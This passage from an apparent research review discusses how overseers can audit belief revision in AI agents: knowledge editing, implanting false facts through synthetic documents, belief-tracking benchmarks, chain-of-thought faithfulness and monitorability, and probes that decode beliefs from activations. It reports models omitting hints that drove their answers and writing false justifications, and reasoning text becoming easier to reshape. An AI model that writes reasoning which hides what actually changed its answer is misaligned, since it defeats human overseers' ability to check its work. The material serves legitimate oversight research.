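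Researchers should also test how the agent acts. They could let it spend a budget on inspections, repairs or bets that depend on the same events, then compute the credences that would make sense of its spending. If those credences were coherent while the stated ones were not, overseers could treat much of the measured incoherence as a fault in how models report probabilities. If the spending could be exploited in the same way as the answers, the incoherence would cost money.

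## Changing one belief and following its consequences

A coherence test can show that an agent's answers conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one belief themselves. They then know exactly what changed, and if they choose the belief well, they also know which other answers should change with it and which should stay the same. An overseer who checks only the changed belief will find it as it should be, so it is more useful to measure how often the connected beliefs are too.

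### Editing a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. Researchers developed it to update old facts and correct mistakes without retraining the whole model. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "Inter Miami". One well-known method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights that seem to store the fact.

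The usual scores measure whether an edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and keeps its answers about other subjects the same. These are all local checks. After an edit to Messi's club, a model could pass them and still answer that he lives in France, where he played before.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested for failures of this kind. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 follow-up questions on average, depending on the type of edit. The questions concern facts at most two steps away from the edited one. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the failures can't be due to missing knowledge.

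In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows how often GPT-2 answered four kinds of follow-up question correctly after an edit with ROME.

| What the follow-up tests | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
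| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

Across the editing methods and models, average accuracy was between 38 and 66 percent. That average includes some easy questions, such as whether the edit also holds under another name for the same subject, which models answered correctly at least 86.8 percent of the time. The last row of the table shows that the edits damaged other facts about the same subject, which the usual scores can miss because they measure damage to other subjects.

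Cohen and colleagues examined samples of the failures and found that the model had kept its old answer in at most 32 percent of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer. An overseer who searched only for old answers would therefore miss most of the failures.

The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many consequences of a fact in its prompt that it missed after an edit. Poor results from editing may therefore come from the editing method, not from how the model revises its beliefs when it reads something new, which matters more for auditing an agent at work.

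### What a rational edit would be

If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is certainly Carminowe's sibling, but most consequences of changing a belief are less certain. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with deciding what a model should believe after an edit, and several apply to any audit of belief revision.

Many new facts fit several possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Nobody knows what probability the model should then give to Obama being American. Larger changes are harder still, because it is difficult even to start listing their consequences. If the Moon were made of cheese, for example, the Apollo astronauts would have either brought back cheese or lied about what they found,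 and much else would change too.

The right change also depends on what the agent already believed. Suppose an agent has seen every object in the world except one, and every raven it has seen is black. If the last object is a green apple, the agent can be certain that all ravens are black. If a million objects remain unseen, the agent learns almost nothing about ravens from the same apple. Two agents can therefore react differently to one observation and both be rational, so an overseer who doesn't know an agent's background beliefs can't tell whether a surprising conclusion is a mistake.

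Edits usually come without a source, too. An agent that reads "The Space Needle is in London" with no explanation might be right to doubt it, but the usual scoring counts doubt as failure. People also find it hard to label consequences that are only probable. For example, experts may disagree about how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. If half of them say 10 percent and half say 90 percent, the average is 50 percent, which none of them believes.

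Hase and colleagues also point out that an edit might change a model's output probabilities but not its stated confidence, or the reverse. Some researchers doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to edit, since it may represent the beliefs of many different authors. If so, an edit could fail to spread because it changed only one author's beliefs.

### Comparing an edit with an exact answer

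To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took people, places and other subjects from the database Wikidata and wrote a text of 204 million tokens containing 100,000 true facts. Some facts made others more likely, so that where a person studied, for example, affected what job they probably had. They then trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on this text alone.

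They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It counts how often each statement appears and calculates the probability of a job by considering every school the person might have attended:

P(job) = sum over schools of P(job | school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit sets the Bayesian model's probability that a woman studied at school A to 95 percent, and that she studied at school B to 5 percent. If 60 percent of school A's graduates and 10 percent of school B's become politicians, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575. The edit counts as a stated amount of evidence, so the model never has to assign it a probability of 1.

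The researchers made 5,000 edits to the language model and compared its answers with those of the Bayesian model. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a linked question, such as what the person's job is.

| Question | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The linked fact | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
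| The linked relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

These edits score almost perfectly on the usual measures, which check that the new answer is in place and that other subjects are unharmed. But when an edit should also have changed a linked fact, the model almost never got that fact right. An overseer who asked about linked facts could still have underestimated the problem, because agreement on them was 76 percent across all the edits. For most edits, the right answer to the linked question did not change, so the model could repeat its old one. The overseer therefore has to score the answers that should change separately from those that should stay the same.

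Hase and colleagues tested only one way of editing a very small language model, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Even before the edits, this one did not seem to handle words such as "not" correctly. The experiment is more useful for showing how to measure the fault than for estimating how common it is in current agents.

### Facts that models learn from documents

A model can also acquire a new belief through training on documents that treat the belief as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents from a detailed description of a world where the fact was true. The description specified details that a one-sentence statement of the fact would leave open, such as whether a year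 would still be the same length under a different law of gravity.

One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

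Training on documents usually made the false fact affect all these tasks, as did a persuasive prompt that stated it. AlphaEdit, a recent method of editing the weights directly, did not. When the researchers told the models to rely on common sense, or had Claude argue against the fact for four turns, the model that had only read the prompt often gave it up, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. More thinking didn't correct the belief either. A Qwen model with the false belief about cakes noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

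*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches by training a model to believe whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned those facts when someone challenged them over several turns.

Follow-up questions alone therefore can't show whether a model will defend a belief or is only assuming it for the task at hand, so an auditor also has to vary the task. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when it had to find the errors in a text that stated it.

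These results are more encouraging for local checks than the earlier editing experiments, because a model that also updates the consequences of a changed belief has fewer hidden errors that local checks would miss. However, the descriptions used to write the documents included some of each fact's implications, so the model may have read that hotter ovens wear out sooner rather than inferred it. Slocum and colleagues also studied isolated facts and left larger, connected systems of belief for later work.

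### Revising a conclusion after a new premise

An agent at work usually changes its beliefs because of something it reads, while its weights stay the same. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested this with a task that psychologists use on people. A model first reads two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

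It should conclude that she will study late in the library. Then it reads a third premise. If that premise is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", most people withdraw the conclusion, since the library might be closed. If the premise is instead "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", they keep the conclusion, since the essay is still reason enough.

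The dataset, Belief-R, has 1,074 questions where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. Wilie and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two groups. They tested about 30 models, and the best were large models from 2024, which scored about 50 percent. A model that never withdrew a conclusion would also average 50 percent, because it would score 0 on the first group and 100 on the second. Models that did well on one group usually did badly on the other, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference.

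The standard is disputable, though. The question asks what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true, and in classical logic the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever the third says about the library. A model that keeps its conclusion may be following the question literally, while the human annotators inferred what the premises suggest but don't state. The annotators often disagreed, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least four of five gave the same answer, about 65 percent of the original set. Like the problems Hase and colleagues describe, this shows how hard it is to grade a revision, even one that involves only three sentences.

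### Following a guess from turn to turn

Belief-R tests one revision, but agents often revise many times in a row. The game Twenty Questions is a convenient test of this because each answer should bring the player closer to a secret word. The 2025 study *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* recorded the probability that a model assigned to the secret word after every turn. Qwen3 models updated this probability poorly, even when the researchers controlled for question quality. After further training, they updated it coherently.

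Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used nearly the same measurement and reached a more favourable result. If b_t is the probability of the true word after turn t, the change is:

change in belief = log b_t − log b_(t−1)

They had two small Qwen3 models read games played by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, the probability of the true word rose steadily, and it rose more in games DeepSeek won. The two findings are compatible if the models move in the right direction but not far enough. Neither study shows whether this is the case, because neither compares the rise with how far the answers should have moved the model.

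Auzina and colleagues then rewarded models during training for asking questions that raised this probability. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 13.3 to 33.7 percent, while training that rewarded only the outcome raised it to 24.4 percent. Its belief in the true word also grew faster during a game. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 10.0 to 24.8 percent, but its measured belief in the true word grew no faster than before. A model can therefore get much better at a task that depends on belief revision without showing improvement in the one belief an auditor measures.

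Following only the true word also leaves out the other candidates. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a standard that covers every candidate on a list. It multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the answer fits, by 0.02 if it doesn't, and by 0.5 if the question has no clear answer for that candidate. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the candidates are a penguin, a trout, a sparrow and a bat, each with a probability of 0.25, and the player learns that the secret animal can't fly. The penguin and the trout should rise to 0.49 each, and the sparrow and the bat should fall to 0.01 each. A model that raised the penguin to 0.49, left the sparrow and the bat at 0.25 and dropped the trout to 0.01 would have made three serious mistakes. If the secret animal was the penguin, checking only its probability would reveal none of them.

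In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) likewise compare models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner over several turns, and they note that most evaluations score only the final answer. Errors in belief matter more when agents choose their own next step. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents' beliefs often drift away from the true state of a problem, after which the agents repeat themselves or take uninformative actions.

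### Separating evidence from drift

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tries to separate belief changes caused by new evidence from those that happen for no good reason over weeks of conversation. The benchmark contains 2,400 histories of a simulated user, each with 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user meets new evidence and changes their mind. In others, there is no new evidence, but the conversation could lead the model to record a change anyway. The model has to estimate the user's views after each session, so the benchmark tests how well a model tracks someone else's beliefs, not how it revises its own.

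The most useful of its four scores for an auditor is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

index = share of evidence sessions with an update − share of no-evidence sessions with an update

An update here is any change in the model's estimate larger than a fixed size. A model that changes its estimate equally often with and without evidence scores zero on the index. When the researchers let the models look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19. A separate accuracy score tests whether updates went in the right direction, which the index doesn't. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy at 0.83, against 0.74 for Claude.

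Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between tracking real changes and resisting drift. Part of this trade-off may come from their formula for scoring drift. The score falls when the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's true view during a session without evidence. If the user's view shifts slightly in such a session, a model that follows it exactly gets the worst possible score, and if the view doesn't shift, every model gets a perfect score.

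An auditor could still use the index's design to test an agent's own beliefs. She would run the same conversation twice, once with a piece of evidence and once with irrelevant text of the same length, and compare how often the agent's credences change.

### How many consequences to check

These tests need only a small window for each question. Every follow-up in RippleEdits concerns a single answer, which a small check can mark right or wrong. This supports the case for step-by-step checking, provided someone knows which follow-ups to ask. The number of possible follow-ups grows quickly with distance from the changed belief. If every belief has links to 20 others, there are about 400 beliefs two steps away and up to 160,000 four steps away.

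An auditor can't ask about every consequence of a changed belief, but she can draw a random sample at each distance from it. She should include consequences that are only probable, since the model in Hase's experiment failed on almost all of those that mattered. She should also ask about some beliefs in more than one kind of task and argue with some of the answers.

She can find some consequences without predicting them. She can tell one copy of the waterworks agent about the roadworks, tell another copy nothing, and ask both the same thousand questions. Any answer that differs is probably a consequence the agent drew from the roadworks, and she can judge whether it makes sense. But if the agent overlooks a consequence, both copies will give the same answer, so the comparison exposes unjustified changes much more easily than missing ones.

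How wide the sample must be depends on whether mistakes close to a changed belief predict mistakes further away, which researchers could measure. They could build a world like Hase's, with chains of linked facts five or six steps long, and give a current agent one new fact in a document that mentions none of its consequences. They would then compare the agent's credence at each step with the exact answer. If agents that revised correctly at one and two steps nearly always revised correctly at five, a few dozen nearby questions would be enough to audit a revision. If distant errors were common even in agents that passed every nearby question, an auditor would have to sample from everything the agent believes.

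## Whether written reasoning records the change of mind

An overseer who tracks how a new fact affects an agent's answers can see which beliefs changed, but she may not be able to tell why. Ideally, the agent's chain of thought would show which evidence changed a belief and by how much. Checks on written steps, including process reward models, depend on this text. If the agent leaves out its real reason, even a careful overseer using these checks will evaluate the wrong argument.

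### Why hard problems need written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for trusting the text. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them from first to last, so the model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. If a calculation needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. The text then serves as working memory, so anyone who reads it sees part of the computation itself.

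Suppose the agent at the waterworks has to combine twelve meter readings with a map of the pipes to work out which section is leaking. If it can't do this in one pass, it has to write down some intermediate estimates, which an overseer can check.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of the model's behaviour. The researchers score it by multiplying the share of problem cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable, and the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

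The argument from working memory applies only to computations the model can't do without writing. A model may become more confident after a second news report without needing to write any steps, in which case it doesn't have to mention that report.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To find out what a chain of thought leaves out, researchers need to know what changed the model's answer. They can ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model answered C the first time and A the second, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

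Anthropic researchers ran such a test in April 2025. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and left out the hint.

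The cause of this belief revision is known, but in most cases it was missing from the text. An overseer who checked the steps would have read an argument for A, might have found nothing wrong with it, and would never have asked whether one professor's opinion deserved so much weight.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They still recommend using it for communication and monitoring, but want developers to test its faithfulness and report the results whenever they rely on it to explain a model.

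### Influence without mention

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of that paper and argue that the hint test mistakes an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any short account has to leave things out. A text can omit the hint and still be influenced by it, for example by dwelling on facts that favour the professor's answer.

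They tested this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let the old reasoning be what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning what it wrote with it. For the hinted answer A:

direct effect = P(A | question with hint, old reasoning) − P(A | question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(A | question, new reasoning) − P(A | question, old reasoning)

Suppose A has a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and the old reasoning. If adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If the plain question with the new reasoning gives 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. The new reasoning then carries the hint's influence even if it never mentions the professor.

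With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts did not mention the hint. Some texts influenced the answer mainly by making the other options less likely. With a hint hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model picking the answer first and justifying it afterwards.

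Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20 percent of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test, and for one of two larger models the figure reached 72 percent. So the reasoning often affected the answer, but in many cases the model gave the same answer without it.

Finally, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Google's small Gemma 3 model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 percent with 16 responses. It stayed below 50 percent for the other two small models. Extra responses made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in metadata or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more responses as evidence that the model's text is often merely incomplete.

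This helps an auditor less than it seems to, because she usually has only one transcript of the decision. If every response had the same 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it about 90 percent of the time. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. When the researchers repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, their findings did not change.

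Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the written steps are a sham. But the auditor still has a problem, because the missing hint is the evidence that changed the agent's mind. If the professor's opinion led the model to list three true facts in favour of A and skip two in favour of C, every written step would pass a check, because the mistake would be in which facts the model included.

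### When the text lags behind the belief

The hint tests examine why a belief changed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined when it changed, using DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on questions with four possible answers. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations for all the text so far. The researchers had trained it on randomly chosen opening portions of other responses.
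- The model itself had to name an answer at once, without further reasoning.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the answer the model had settled on. It could also reply that the text did not yet show one.

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model keeps writing as though undecided after its answer has become predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

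The comparison used MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the easier set, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together. The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed as the text went on. A value near zero means that the text and the activations became informative at about the same rate.

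| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's result on hard questions matches the prediction of the working-memory argument. GPT-OSS shows the same tendency, but much less clearly. Smaller versions of R1 also had a smaller gap on the easy questions, presumably because those questions were harder for them.

Two of R1's responses show the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned more than 90 percent probability to one answer before the first step, and its estimate never changed. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions and corrected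 itself. The probe's estimate changed at about the same time, so an overseer could have audited that change of mind from the text.

Written reasoning is not generally a reliable record of when a model changes its mind. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the model appeared to backtrack, reconsider or suddenly realise something. In R1's responses to the easier questions, such steps made up 2.0 percent of the text when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 percent otherwise. Apparent changes of mind were therefore more common when the probe found uncertainty, but they also occurred when it found none.

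The researchers then tested whether these steps came within ten steps of a shift in the probe's estimate, defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next. For R1 on easy questions, written reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift, but this did not hold on hard questions. For GPT-OSS, written reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with the window size and the threshold for a shift. An auditor who reads "wait, that can't be right" therefore can't assume that the belief changed at that step, and may examine the wrong evidence if she checks only the lines around it.

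The probe is an imperfect standard of comparison because it learns to predict the model's eventual answer, which can be predictable before the model has in any sense settled on it. This is less likely to explain the results on easy questions, where the model could name its final choice almost at once when forced to answer. Multiple-choice questions also differ from most belief revision, in which a credence moves by degrees.

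*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks, which complicates the contrast between easy and hard tasks. Both findings can be true, because the text on a hard question may reflect changes in the model's belief as they happen and still be difficult for a monitor to follow.

Which judgements count as hard matters for auditing belief revision. Locating a leak from twelve readings is probably hard, but becoming more confident because a second outlet has reported the same story probably isn't. The copied report may therefore be one of the easy cases, where the written reasoning is least reliable.

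### Whether the text will stay informative

The line between easy and hard moves as models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined four influences: the initial training on text, the model's architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote. The researchers did not measure monitorability directly. They used two proxies, which they call imperfect:

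- how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning
- how well it can change its reasoning text when instructed to, which they call controllability

Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

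The first proxy bears on the argument from working memory. A model that can do more in one pass has less need to write, so fewer of its revisions have to appear in the text. The second matters even for an agent that makes honest mistakes. If a model can reword its reasoning freely and still do the task, the wording depends less on the computation. A developer who asked for brief, confident reasoning might therefore remove the doubts from the text without changing the model's belief.

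Controllability, or how often a model follows instructions to modify its reasoning, has risen quickly. OpenAI earlier found surprisingly low scores, which fell further with more post-training, and called them good news for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later figures for chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

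Developers have some control over how much a model writes. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power for the same result.

### Training for informative reasoning

Ordinary training rewards a model for good answers, so its reasoning needs to contain only what helps it produce them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards the reasoning for being informative about the answer. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each with its own output. The reward for the i-th pair is:

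reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × log [ P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

Here oᵢ is the output that followed zᵢ. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning the model wrote for that prompt. Suppose the waterworks agent writes four chains of thought, and one ends in the one-token answer "valve". If the probability of that answer is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't improve a prediction made from the prompt alone.

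The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which output it produces after a given text, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly. A language model rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed and whether a person could follow them. The combined score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after the training for brevity. The new training recovered 56 percent of this loss while keeping 80 percent of the saving in tokens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

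They also looked for passages that influenced the final answer. They cut the text off just before and just after a passage, let the model continue from each point many times, and compared how often it reached the original answer. A passage counted as influential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it had changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points.

| GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond | Texts with at least one influential passage |
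|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9% |
| After training for brevity | 37.4% |
| After further training for informative reasoning | 41.9% |

The margins of error are about seven points either way, so the recovery is uncertain. More strikingly, in over half the texts, even from the original model, no single passage had a clear effect of this size. In some of these texts, the answer may have been settled from the start. In others, the probability may have moved through many small changes, so an overseer would find no single step at which the model changed its mind.

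The training rewards a text for predicting the answer, but an auditor also needs to know whether the reasoning is sound. "Two outlets report that she has resigned, so I am 90 percent confident" predicts the answer very well, even if one outlet only reprinted the other's report and the agent wrongly counted it as a second source. More informative reasoning can make such a mistake easier to find, but the auditor still has to notice it. The training may also change the agent under audit. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy, from replacement, where its reasoning and answer both change. Their experiments used both ordinary models and models with deliberately degraded reasoning, and they have not yet shown that the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

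### Missing from the text or missed by the reader

*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* gives two necessary conditions for auditing written reasoning. The text must contain enough information about the property in question, and the monitor must be able to extract it.

In the resignation case, the agent might become more confident because of the second report but write that a fall in the share price convinced it. The overseer then couldn't find the double counting in the text. Alternatively, the agent might note at step 3 that the second outlet credits its story to the first, then write at step 40 that a second outlet has confirmed the resignation. The text would then contain everything the overseer needs to find the double counting, but a checker that sees only step 40 and the lines around it will pass the step.

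If a reader can't detect errors that the text omits, then:

share of faulty revisions caught = share visible in the text × share of those the reader notices

If the written reasoning shows 60 percent of faulty revisions and the reader notices half of those, the audit catches 30 percent of all faulty revisions. A perfect reader would catch 60 percent. Catching more would require fuller written reasoning or another source of evidence.

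The second kind of failure is common in at least one setting, the mathematical solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues studied. Their models recognised far more inherited errors when given premise links, even though the facts were already in the text. A wider window alone is therefore not enough, because the reader also has to know which earlier lines bear on the current one.

A fuller transcript can even make a monitor miss more. The UK AI Security Institute found this in a simulation that, according to Exame, OpenAI describes in a system card. The same could happen with honest mistakes, because a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion may reassure a reader who would have been suspicious of the conclusion alone.

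The two failures need different remedies. When the reader misses something in the text, an overseer can use a stronger model, link each step to its premises, or have the reader search specifically for shared sources. When the text itself is incomplete, she can ask the agent which reports it relied on and where each came from. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that follow-up questions improved monitoring. But the agent's reply is also generated text, so it too may omit what changed the belief.

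### How to tell the two failures apart

Researchers could measure both shares by controlling the evidence. They could give a current agent pairs of news reports, some independent and some copied, and include each report's origin somewhere in the documents. They could then run each case with and without the second report to learn how far it moved the agent's credence, whatever the agent wrote about it.

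They would also have the agent answer some cases immediately, with no written reasoning. If its credence moved just as far, the agent did not need the text as working memory for the revision, and the best argument for relying on the text would not apply to that revision. If the agent revised its credence only when it could write, that would support the argument in the kind of case that matters here.

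For every wrong revision, people who knew the right answer would then read the whole transcript and record whether it contained the second report and its origin. The researchers would also give the transcripts to checkers that see one step at a time and to checkers that see everything. They should use several models as checkers, so that one weak checker does not make the text look uninformative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses three.

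If most transcripts contained the fault and only the one-step checkers missed it, overseers could keep relying on written reasoning and focus on building better checkers. If the checkers that saw the whole transcript also missed it, showing checkers more of the transcript would not be enough. If most transcripts never mentioned the report that changed the agent's credence, improving the checkers would not help, and overseers would have to look for the revision in the agent's behaviour or activations.

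## Reading the belief state from activations

When an agent's written reasoning leaves out what changed its credence, an auditor can look for the change in the model's activations. Some researchers hope to decode the model's whole belief state from its activations, which would let an auditor inspect all of it at once instead of inferring it from single beliefs. Researchers have come close to decoding the whole belief state in very small models.

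### The shape of belief in a small model

The clearest results come from processes simple enough for exact calculation. A hidden Markov process has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows the cycle but joins it at an unknown point has to work out from the digits where the process is.

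She starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After each digit x, Bayes' rule gives her new probability for state j:

new P(j) = Σᵢ P(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here P(i) is her old probability for state i, P(x, j | i) is the chance that a process in state i emits x and moves to j, and P(x) is the overall chance of x. If the first digit is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (1/3 × 1) or a random digit that happened to be 0 (1/3 × 1/2). The fixed 0 is twice as likely, and a fixed 1 always follows it.

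| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of these rows give the same forecast for the next digit from very different beliefs. The observer knows exactly where the process is after 0 and 1 but has no idea at the start. A model that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this difference and predict later digits badly.

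Each belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a three-state process, Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on nothing but the symbols. They then recorded the 64 activations in its last layer and used linear regression to find a map from activations to beliefs:

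b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the list of activations, b is the list of correct probabilities for the three states, and W and c are the numbers the regression fits. The researchers plotted the map's output and saw the fractal. The map only adds up weighted activations, so it could hardly have done the Bayesian calculation itself.

The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and plotted the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which activations, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. For this one process, then, an observer can read the network's full belief state from its activations without asking it questions.

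### How attention constrains the update

Bayes' rule works in sequence, because each new belief depends on the last. Attention looks at all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a network with a single attention layer can do about this. It starts from the probability of a state before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

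P(state) + Σₛ [ P(state | symbol s) − P(state) ]

Each correction depends only on its own symbol and how far back that symbol is. The formula predicted the network's attention patterns and the arrangement of its activations just after attention. That arrangement was a different fractal from the one formed by the correct beliefs. The correct fractal appeared only after the next stage of the network transformed the activations.

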